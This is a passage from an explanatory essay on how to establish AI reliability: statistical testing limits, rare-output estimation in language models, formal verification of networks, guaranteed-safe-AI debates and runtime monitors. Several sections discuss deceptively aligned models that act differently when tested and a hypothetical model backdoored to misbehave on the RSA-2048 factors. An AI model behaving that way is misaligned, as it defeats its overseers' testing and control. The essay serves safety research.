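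Butler and Finelli pointed out that combining separately written programs does not avoid the need for very long tests. Suppose two teams write separate programs for the same job, and each program fails once in 100,000 hours. Testing each program takes 300,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the rates multiply, so both programs fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But somebody also has to establish that the failures are independent, and joint failures are so rare that this takes about as long as testing the pair directly. In earlier experiments, programmers who worked separately often made mistakes that caused their programs to fail on the same inputs.

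In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered what an assessor should believe after a clean record, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If the assessor starts out treating all failure rates as equally likely, then after $t$ hours without a failure

$$\Pr(\text{no failure in the next } x \text{ hours}) = \frac{t}{t+x}.$$

So a system that has run for a billion hours without a failure has only an even chance of running for another billion without one. The same formula works for tests. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the chance of a million uses without one is about 1%.

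But the conclusion depends heavily on the assessor's starting belief. Someone who gives the program a 50% chance of being perfect, and otherwise treats all failure rates as equally likely, will be 99.99% sure that it is perfect after the same 10,000 tests. The tests practically rule out high failure rates, but they can hardly distinguish a perfect program from one that fails once in a million uses, so any confidence about which it is comes from the starting belief. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that a practical amount of testing can make an assessor confident of extreme reliability only if other evidence already strongly supported it.

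Self-driving cars have a less extreme target. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety*, in 2016, how far a fleet would have to drive to match American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives

$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Injuries and minor crashes are much more common, so developers can get evidence about them sooner, but a car that rarely scrapes a bumper may still have a rare and deadly fault.

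### When the record does not carry over

All these figures assume that the tests resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real inputs are of a kind that never appeared in the tests. The system could fail on all of them, causing 10,000 failures a day at a million uses a day, and the test record would look the same. If the tests included every kind of input but in the wrong proportions, and no input is more than $r$ times as common in use as in the tests, the bound becomes $3r/n$. With $r = 20$, 10,000 clean tests give a bound of 0.6% instead of 0.03%. But developers rarely know $r$, and people who try to make a system misbehave can make $r$ very large.

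Tests may also depend on each other. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses 7,725 queries to a language model: 309 queries in 25 paraphrases each. If these were independent tests and none failed, the bound would be 0.04%. But if paraphrases of one query always succeeded or failed together, they would count as only 309 tests, and the bound would be 1%. Repairs cause a similar problem. When developers fix a failure and rerun the same tests, a clean result partly reflects the fix for those particular tests, and the earlier results apply only to the system before the fix.

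The most serious problem for the argument is that the system may behave differently when it is under test. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that a deceptively aligned model might look for clues about whether it is in training or in real use. The rule of three would then give a valid bound only on failures during tests, and more tests of the same kind would not give one for failures in use.

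### Forecasts from near misses

Tests can provide more information than a count of failures. A language model's output is partly random, so a harmful query that the model refused once might succeed on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that it produces a given behaviour. They then extrapolate from the highest probabilities in a small test to the highest ones in a large deployment.

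Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that $-\log Q(n)$ tends to shrink as a power of $n$. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 10,000. Then $-\log Q$ has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Each further tenfold increase in $n$ should again reduce it by a third, to 6.1 and then 4.1. The forecast elicitation probability is therefore 0.2% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000, even if the model never misbehaved in the small test.

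They tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their settings, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries did so 72% of the time.

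This gets much more out of a clean record than the rule of three does, but Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source. The forecast also extrapolates from the ten riskiest test queries, so it works only if risk rises gradually from query to query. If a model misbehaves only when it reads a secret password, all the other queries may have an elicitation probability close to zero, with no trend to extrapolate.

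### Failures too rare to sample

Low probability estimation is an attempt to find the probability of a rare output from the way a model works, with too little computing power to wait for the output to occur. Write $M(x)$ for the model's output on input $x$, and let $C$ be 1 for catastrophic outputs and 0 for all others. The task is to estimate

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\left[C(M(x)) = 1\right]$$

for a stated distribution of inputs $D$. If this probability is one in a billion, 10,000 samples will almost certainly contain no catastrophe, and they would look the same if it were one in a trillion.

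Wu and Hilton, who worked at ARC, ran the first such experiments on language models. They used small models with one, two or four layers, and simple random prompts such as strings of hexadecimal digits. Their "catastrophe" was a harmless event in which the model's top choice for the next token was one particular token. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each type of prompt to find tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

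The first group of methods used importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose a word occurs in one prompt in a million and always triggers the output. Among 65,536 ordinary prompts, the word will probably not occur. If the testers make it a thousand times more common, about 66 prompts will trigger the output. They count each of these as a thousandth of a case, which gives an estimate of about one in a million.

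Importance sampling only works if testers can find inputs that trigger the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any text into a 256-bit code. Nobody can find a text that produces a given code, but we can easily estimate the probability of that code as $2^{-256}$ by treating the output as random.

Their other main method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), therefore splits the activations just before the model's output into two parts instead of searching for triggers. The parts are uncorrelated across the sample, and QLD treats them as independent, so it can combine any first part with any second part. This gives 4.3 billion artificial combinations from 65,536 runs, and QLD counts how many of them would produce the rare token. The weak point is the assumption of independence, because uncorrelated quantities can still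 depend on each other, as the hall light and its switches did.

In these tests, both versions of importance sampling did better than QLD. QLD did better than a method that fitted a bell curve to the gap between the rare token's score and the highest score. That method was barely better than always guessing the same number.

The ranking depends partly on how one scores the estimates. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $q$, Wu and Hilton used the loss

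$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1.$$

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Several methods often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which developers would not have in practice.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero and so needs no such adjustment. They found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, which gives a developer no more information than a clean test record. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Their method approaches the rare event in stages, so that nine stages, each with a probability of one in ten, give a probability of one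 in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, this method did better than QLD on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, QLD did better because it tended to overestimate.

These experiments fall far short of supporting a safety claim. One reason is the size of the models. The prompts also consisted of tokens drawn independently of each other, and the event was a single token, which a filter could easily block. Wu and Hilton note that worrying behaviour is more likely to involve long texts or a series of actions in the outside world.

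### The Matching Sampling Principle

*Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) has since made ARC's goal more precise by proposing the Matching Sampling Principle. Roughly, for any type of neural network there should be an estimator that works out the average output from the network's structure, at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. If sampling uses $N$ runs, the estimator's expected squared error should be at most the variance of a single output divided by $N$. The estimator may use an explanation of the network that is not much longer than the list of weights. It also has to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't simply state the answer.

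The estimator has to be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not fully defined. The most important requirement is that it never assume unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. Suppose a network outputs 1 on 100 inputs, while the known structure suggests an average of 0. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those 100 inputs and keep its estimate for all the others at 0 until it had an explanation for the pattern. This counterintuitive rule addresses deceptive models, whose good behaviour on tested inputs is not evidence of how they behave on the rest. ARC extends the rule to every component of the model, because a hidden plan might depend on how the components interact.

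An estimator that only matched the accuracy of sampling would be useless for rare failures. If a failure has probability $p$, the typical error of $N$ samples is about $\sqrt{p/N}$, which is larger than $p$ once $p$ is below $1/N$. ARC hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling on every network will do far better on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the catastrophe has probability $10^{-18}$. Estimating the three separate probabilities would take about three million samples, while sampling the catastrophe directly would take around $10^{18}$.

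The main result so far concerns networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a basic type of network, with inputs drawn from a bell curve. Its method calculates how the distribution of values changes from layer to layer, without running the network on any inputs. In the simplest case, a neuron replaces negative values with zero and its input follows a standard bell curve, so its average output is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. Values in later layers no longer follow an exact bell curve, so the method also tracks cumulants, statistics that include means and covariances and, at higher orders, measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve.

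For a network with $n$ neurons per layer, sampling needs time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach an error of about $\varepsilon$. Wu and colleagues prove that their best method needs only time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$ when $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the number of layers is fixed and the neurons compute polynomials. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer and ordinary neurons, it was around 1,000 times more efficient than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times more efficient with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

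The advantage grew for rare events. With about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30%. At such probabilities, sampling is worse than guessing zero. This is good evidence that analysing a network can reveal failure rates that testing cannot, at least in a favourable case.

Random networks are a very favourable case for this method, however. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method relies on random weights and often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimised the code. Training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, and the method would need information about which ones to track, which ARC hopes to collect during training. ARC eventually wants to train models to lower the estimated probability of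 a disaster, including disasters that never occur in the training data. In a first trial, training a small network this way worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve the estimates for random networks. The organisers at AIcrowd call methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

### Three rare traits

Even a perfect analysis of the model would leave a question about its inputs. Suppose the analysis finds that a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, all at once. In 10,000 real prompts, each trait appears twice. The probability of all three together depends on how the traits are related:

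| Relation between the traits | Probability of all three | Frequency at a million prompts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | $(2/10{,}000)^3 = 8 \times 10^{-12}$ | once in about 340 years |
| Two always coincide, the third is independent | $4 \times 10^{-8}$ | once in 25 days |
| All three always coincide | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 200 times a day |

The highest estimate is 25 million times the lowest. Testers could check whether the traits turned up in the same prompts, but two untrue prompts are too few to show much. Even if neither was unkind, the reasoning behind the rule of three allows that up to 78% of untrue prompts could be, since at that rate there is still a 5% chance that neither of two would be unkind. The traits are also unlikely to be independent, because someone who writes an extremely unkind prompt may be more likely than others to write an untrue one. Butler and Finelli found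 the same difficulty with pairs of programs.

The missing correlation is a fact about the people who write prompts, and the model's weights may not encode it. ARC accepts that some facts about inputs can only be learned by observation, such as how often people ask for help with homework rather than relationships. It considers sampling safe for this purpose because training may have shaped the model to fool its developers, but nothing has shaped the world's prompts that way. Even so, 10,000 prompts are too few to measure the correlation.

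ARC replies that developers don't need a better estimate than the model's own. A good explanation of the model should include a link between unkindness and untruth if the weights encode one, and otherwise the developers can do without it. This makes some sense for a model that is waiting for an opportunity to betray its developers, because such a model presumably has some expectation of how often the opportunity will arise. An estimator that recovered this expectation could expose the plan.

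The reply is much weaker for accidental failures. A model that breaks down on a strange mixture of traits may contain no information about how often that mixture occurs, and operators still want to know whether to expect 200 breakdowns a day or one in 340 years. It is also unclear what it means for a model to "know" a probability that it never states. If knowing means having a belief that the model uses in its planning, developers again face the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and it is hard to see how calculating probabilities layer by layer would help.

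For deceptive models, Wu and Hilton suggest that developers could replace the real distribution with one wide enough to give every possible input at least a tiny probability, and check whether the estimated probability of catastrophe is above zero. To prevent false alarms, the definition of catastrophe would have to exclude anything a model might do by accident.

An old example from Christiano shows how small the probability could be. A model might behave well until it reads the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. Once somebody factorises it, the model could recognise the factors by multiplying them. Anyone who designs the test distribution before then can only guess the factors, so the distribution would probably give them a probability below $10^{-300}$. Even a correct estimate of the probability of failure would be so small that training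 the model to reduce it would hardly affect the model's plan to misbehave. ARC accepts that it would need a more sophisticated method for such cases.

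## Can formal verification give the guarantee that detectors cannot?

A model that misbehaves only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048 would pass any realistic number of tests, because nobody can yet write down that input. Formal verification does not depend on finding or sampling the input, because a program called a verifier tries to prove that the system meets its specification for every input in a chosen set $S$. Most verifiers search for a counterexample, an input in $S$ whose output violates the specification. They may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time, in which case the system may still meet the specification.

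### Exact solvers

Many networks alternate weighted sums with the rectified linear unit, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Weighted sums are easy to reason about because the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear equations and inequalities, handles thousands of them quickly. Each ReLU neuron has two possible states. It is either active, with an output equal to its input, or inactive, with an output of 0. Once we fix the state of every neuron, the whole network is linear and the simplex method can look for a counterexample. But $n$ neurons have up to $2^n$ combinations of states.

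*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoided most of these choices. Its solver gives each neuron separate variables for its values before and after the ReLU, and at first allows those values to be inconsistent with the ReLU. It then fixes the inconsistencies one at a time, and only occasionally has to try the active and inactive cases separately. Reluplex handled networks with 300 neurons, while earlier specialised tools could handle a single layer of 10 to 20.

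The 45 networks in their study came from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network receives five numbers about the aircraft and an intruder, such as their speeds and courses, and advises whether to turn. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and is never "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close and on a collision course. These proofs cover infinitely many situations, most of which would never occur in a test flight. They do not show that the aircraft will never collide, since that also depends on how both aircraft move after the advice.

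They also proved that verification is NP-complete, so a solver that was fast on every network would also be fast on thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be 1 for true and 0 for false. The condition "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$" becomes

$$1 - \text{ReLU}(c - a - b),$$

which is 0 if $c$ is true and the other two are false, and 1 in every other case. A network that adds up $m$ such conditions outputs $m$ only if all of them are true. Proving that its output always stays below $m$ therefore means proving that the puzzle has no solution. (A few extra neurons rule out inputs between 0 and 1.)

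This result concerns the worst case. A yearly competition for verifiers now includes 100 puzzles of this type, with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all of them, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

### Bounds, and how to tighten them

Most leading verifiers now begin with bound propagation, which calculates a range for each neuron, layer by layer. It is fast, but the ranges can be much too wide. Take a network with two identical neurons:

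$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x), \qquad 0 \le x \le 1.$$

The output $y$ is always 0. But if we only know that each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, the difference could be anything from −1 to 1. These bounds do not prove that $y$ is at most 0.5, because the calculation treats the two neurons as if they varied independently.

Branch-and-bound splits the problem into parts and bounds each part separately:

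| Range of $x$ | Range of each ReLU | Bounds on $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 |

In both halves $y$ is at most 0.5, which completes the proof. We would need ten pieces to show that $y$ is at most 0.1, and no finite number of pieces would show that it is exactly 0.

It is better to carry formulas forward instead of numbers. For $x$ between 0 and 1, each ReLU simply equals $x$, so $y = x - x = 0$ without any splitting. This is harder when a neuron is undecided, meaning that its input can be negative or positive within $S$. If $x$ runs from −1 to 1, a verifier can enclose the ReLU between two straight lines:

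$$\alpha x \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(x) \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad y \le \frac{x+1}{2} - \alpha x,$$

for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0$ the bound on $y$ rises to 1, while with $\alpha = 1/2$ it is 1/2 everywhere, so a good choice of slope proves the original property. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, optimises such slopes in large networks.

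To prove that $y$ is at most 0.1, the verifier can split on the neuron instead of the input. If $x$ is positive, both ReLUs equal $x$. Otherwise, both equal 0. Either way $y = 0$, so checking two cases gives the exact answer.

### Why the number of cases explodes

Halving the range of each of $d$ inputs creates $2^d$ boxes. For an aircraft network with five inputs, that is only 32 boxes, or 100,000 if each range is cut into ten pieces. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input numbers, halving each range creates about $10^{925}$ boxes. Splitting on neurons creates up to $2^k$ cases for $k$ undecided neurons, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ when $k = 300$. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this growth as the main limit on solvers that treat every ReLU as an either-or choice.

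In practice there are usually far fewer cases. If $S$ is small, most neurons stay active or inactive throughout it and need no splitting. Many combinations are also impossible. In a single layer, each neuron switches on along a flat boundary in the space of inputs, and $n$ such boundaries divide a $d$-dimensional space into at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{n}{i}$$

regions. With 300 neurons and five inputs, this is about 20 billion, which is a tiny fraction of $2^{300}$. With 300 inputs or more, it is $2^{300}$ again. Further layers can add more regions. Verifiers therefore do best when a network has few inputs or when the set $S$ is very small.

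### What verifiers can prove in 2026

In the main part of the 2026 competition, thirteen tools received 3,373 questions, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. α,β-CROWN decided 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Here are its results on some of the benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters | Time per question | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
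| Text classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9–1.8 million | up to 8 minutes | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

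Verification tools have improved a lot. Some questions about the aircraft networks originally took days to answer, and the runs for others never finished. Three tools have now answered all 186 in under two minutes each.

The overall share of 94% is weak evidence about a typical network, because almost a third of the questions concern the tiny text classifiers. The benchmark designers also chose which questions to include. For the vision transformers, they removed images that a simple method could already verify and images for which they could find a counterexample.

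Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions. This could be a real advance, but the selection makes it hard to tell. With the known counterexamples removed, a wrong answer of "proved" would probably not have been caught, and ACT lost points for ten faulty answers on other benchmarks.

Verifiers are software and have bugs. Ladner and colleagues list 94 answers from one established tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, 58 from another and one from the winner. The tool in second place, vibecheck, had none, although its developers created it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organisers would eventually like every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, so that nobody has to trust the tool. Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, whereas a deployed network rounds at every step.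 An output very close to a boundary may therefore fall on the wrong side of it.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One CIFAR-10 classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 2 steps in each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, classified 84% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66% that no such change would make it wrong. For a similar network trained to withstand 8 steps, the figures were 57% and 35%.

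All these networks are small compared with current language models. Some openly available ones have around a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and more than ten million times as many as the vision transformers. Those transformers use the same basic architecture as language models, and the winning tool could verify them only 62% of the time. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states that exact solvers and bound-based methods still apply only to small networks, but predicts that progress will eventually make some individual properties provable for models with billions of parameters.

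### Proofs about transformers

A verifier can already bound the behaviour of a full language model if $S$ contains a single prompt. *BEAVER* (2025) bounds the probability that the model's reply to that prompt has a given property, such as containing no email address. It builds a tree of possible replies with their exact probabilities. Suppose the completed replies without an address have a total probability of 0.90, and those with one have a total of 0.02. Unfinished replies account for the remaining 0.08, so the probability that the model complies is between 0.90 and 0.98. Exploring more of the tree might narrow this range to between 0.970 and 0.976. The bounds are valid whenever the user stops the search.

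Long replies are difficult for this method. If each of 500 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole reply has a probability of about $10^{-23}$, and a tree of complete replies would cover almost none of the total probability. The bounds can then be narrow only if the opening words determine whether the reply has the property. A result for one prompt also doesn't apply to other prompts, so the method could not find the model triggered by the factors of RSA-2048.

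In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an understanding of a network's internal algorithm to shorten a proof about it. They trained small transformers to find the largest of $K$ numbers, and proved lower bounds on their accuracy over all possible lists. Running the model on every list would also prove such a bound. With 64 possible numbers, that takes about 17 million runs for lists of four, but about $10^{36}$ for lists of twenty. If we know the model gives most weight to the largest number and copies it to the output, we can prove those two facts separately and skip most of the lists.

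"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tested 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. This suggests that proofs can be used to measure how good an explanation is. The main obstacle was structureless errors, which are small deviations from the explained algorithm that follow no pattern. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all the deviations are in the same direction. A hundred deviations of up to 0.01 can add up to 1, although they would typically add up to less than 0.1 if they were random. ARC's estimators can treat unexplained deviations as noise, which gives realistic numbers, but these are estimates and not proven bounds.

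Max Tegmark described another approach in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. A program extracts the algorithm that a trained network has learned and writes it in Python. A proof in the verification language Dafny then shows that the code is correct. In his example, which he calls a toy example, the network had learned to add numbers, and the proof covered numbers of any size. The proof applies to the Python code, so developers would have to deploy the code instead of the network. It is unclear whether most of what a language model does, such as judging the tone of a letter, could be written as a program short enough for people to check.

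### Nobody can yet specify normal behaviour

Even with faster verifiers, people would still have to decide what to prove. The competition's specifications are precise because their designers reduced each one to inequalities, such as "if no pixel changes by more than one step, the label stays the same". A proof of that property does not cover larger changes. In one benchmark, the set $S$ covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre, which is less than a camera on a moving car will vibrate.

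Some designers describe richer changes using a second network. In one benchmark, an image generator slants handwritten digits, and a verifier has to prove that a classifier classifies every slanted version correctly. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved this in 64 of 72 cases. Each proof covers only the images the generator can produce, which may not match the way real handwriting slants.

The text classifiers in the competition show the same difficulty with language. Some of them detect when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, since the chatbot may have to disclose that it isn't. The designers took a question, produced misspelled and reworded versions of it, and used a language model to convert each version into 30 numbers. The smallest box that contains all the versions is $S$, and the classifier should give the right label everywhere in it. In 61% of the cases, the classifier got at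 least one point in the box wrong. But such a point may not correspond to any sentence, so it need not be a real failure. A new rewording can also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

"The system behaves normally" has no translation into a formula. To prove that a car recognises every pedestrian, engineers would need a formula that is true of exactly those images that show a pedestrian. Anyone who had this formula could use it instead of the network. For language, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* notes that nobody has an adequate mathematical description of which changes to a text preserve its meaning. A proof can therefore show only that a system meets requirements somebody has written down, and no list of these so far covers all of normal behaviour.

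### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes to specify the consequences of an AI system's outputs instead of the outputs themselves. This requires a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes. A verifier must then produce a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

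The world model doesn't have to predict everything correctly if it allows for everything that could happen. Suppose a car needs two seconds to stop, and the model allows pedestrians to walk in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. The verifier can then prove that the car will have stopped before anyone now more than 6 metres from its path can step into it. But the proof does not apply to cyclists, because a cyclist at 8 metres per second could cover those 6 metres in less than a second. Raising the limit to 15 metres per second would include them, but the car could then drive only when nobody was within 30 metres of its path, so it would hardly move in a city.

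Critics doubt that a model can be broad enough to be true and still narrow enough to be useful. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having complete sets of rules, and that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that one proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since we don't know what much of our own genetic material does.

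One reply is that the critics attack a stronger claim than the advocates make. Dickson understood the advocates to promise a failure rate of zero, and Martinez Suñe answered that a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. The proposal also says that a world model needs only as much detail as the specification and the intended use require.

This makes the proposal more plausible, but a probability calculated from a world model is only as accurate as the model. Suppose the verifier proves that the risk of a disaster is one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the model omits something important. If the omission makes a disaster likely, the actual risk is closer to one in a thousand, and a better verifier would not reduce it.

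Some advocates also argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that any safety property that holds must have a proof. But the theorem only concerns what follows from a given set of axioms. It does not supply axioms that describe the world, and the proof could be too long to find.

Human psychology is an even harder case. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, defends it partly as a way to use systems that are unsafe to talk to directly because they may be able to exploit human psychology. A commenter asked how anyone would specify that a system must not do this, or model every way a person might react. The commenter also asked how much valuable work would remain if such systems were used only for tasks with formally checkable results.

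The two sides come closest to agreeing about ordinary software, where the "world" is a computer that engineers can describe precisely. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write formally verified programs, but he does not consider this a substitute for AI safety work. He also thinks that developers who built only such tools would lose out to those who built generally capable AI.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) suggests that agents could learn world models from experience and build simplified versions that a verifier can analyse. The agents would keep updating both and detect when their behaviour departed from the specification. The paper cites work on learning world models with a measurable error. If developers measure that error on past experience, however, the measurement is subject to the same conditions as any other test record,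 and the error may be much larger in a new situation.

### Checking that the proof applies

Every proof in this section holds only for inputs in $S$, and some also depend on a world model, so an operator still has to know whether these conditions are met. Another commenter on the defence of guaranteed safe AI called runtime monitoring an excellent idea, but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but not of these proofs.

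For the inputs, the check can be very simple. If $S$ is a box, each input number $x_i$ has a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$, and the monitor tests whether

$$l_i \le x_i \le u_i \quad \text{for all } i.$$

For the 30 numbers that describe a sentence, this takes 60 comparisons. Unlike an OOD detector, the box check makes no errors about whether the input lies in $S$, and if it does, the proof applies to it. The check is exact under these conditions:

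- A formula that the monitor can evaluate defines $S$.
- The monitor checks the same numbers that the network receives, after any resizing or other processing.
- The deployed network is the one that the verifier analysed, and the proof allows for rounding.

A set such as "all night scenes with a pedestrian" fails the first condition, so the monitor would again need a learned detector, which would miss some cases. Membership is also hard to check when a generator defines the set, because the monitor would have to determine whether any setting of the generator produces the image.

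Even an exact check applies to the measured input, not the physical situation. Suppose engineers have proved that an aircraft network gives the right advice whenever the intruder is more than 10 kilometres away. If the sensor can be wrong by half a kilometre, a reading of 10.2 could mean a true distance of 9.7. The monitor should therefore accept only readings above 10.5, and this is safe only if the sensor's error never exceeds half a kilometre.

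For images, the check would be exact but nearly useless, because the monitor would raise an alarm for practically every image. If camera noise gives each of the 3,072 numbers in a photograph an independent 10% chance of differing by more than one step from an earlier photograph of the same scene, the probability that the new photograph lies in the one-step box around the earlier one is $0.9^{3072}$, or about $10^{-141}$. If an image did fall into a box where people already knew the right label, the monitor could output that label without running the network.

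The combination is more useful for control systems, where there are few inputs and the property concerns what the system does next. One competition benchmark covers control tasks whose state consists of two to six numbers. The verifier has to prove, over the whole range of states, that every state in a certain region is safe and that the system never leaves this region once inside. If the proof succeeds, it is enough to check once that the system starts inside the region, for as long as the model of its motion is accurate. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved the property in six of the benchmark's twelve cases and refuted it in the other six.

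The model of motion needs its own check. In another benchmark, the proof covers a small drone, and a neural network only approximates its motion. A monitor could compare each predicted state with the measured one and raise an alarm if they differ by more than the proof allows. A gust of wind that is too strong would trigger the alarm only after moving the drone, so the proved region has to leave enough room for a backup controller to take over.

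## What can a runtime monitor guarantee about a deployed agent?

A drone's monitor can compare a few numbers with a region that a verifier has already proved safe. An agent built on a language model is harder to monitor this way. It receives a task, picks a tool such as a web browser, an email program or a command line, reads the result and picks again, perhaps thousands of times. Nobody can yet prove much about the network that makes these choices, but engineers can place a check between the network and its tools so that only actions that pass take effect. Computer scientists worked out what such a check can guarantee long before language models existed.

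### What a single run can reveal

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors that watch a system step by step and stop it when its next step would break a policy. Such a monitor has a record of the steps so far, but no information about later steps or about what the system would have done with other inputs. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Let $P$ be the set of permitted runs. It is a safety property if every forbidden run $\sigma$ has a finite opening that no continuation $\tau$ can repair:

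$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \text{for some } i, \quad \sigma_1 \dots \sigma_i \, \tau \notin P \;\text{ for every } \tau.$$

"The agent never deletes a customer's record" is a safety property, because nothing the agent does after a deletion can make the run acceptable again. "The agent eventually answers every customer" is a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens. A monitor can never establish that the agent has violated it, because the answer could still come however long a customer has waited. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, credit Alpern and Schneider with the first formal definition of liveness and with the proof that every requirement on single runs combines a safety property and a liveness property. A monitor of this type can enforce only the safety part.

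A deadline turns a requirement to answer "eventually" into a safety property, but a monitor may still be unable to guarantee an answer. Suppose the agent must answer within 60 seconds. A monitor can detect that the time has run out, but Schneider points out that it cannot enforce such a limit, because time keeps passing after it stops the agent. If the limit is 60 steps instead, the monitor can enforce the policy by stopping the agent in time, but the customer still has no answer.

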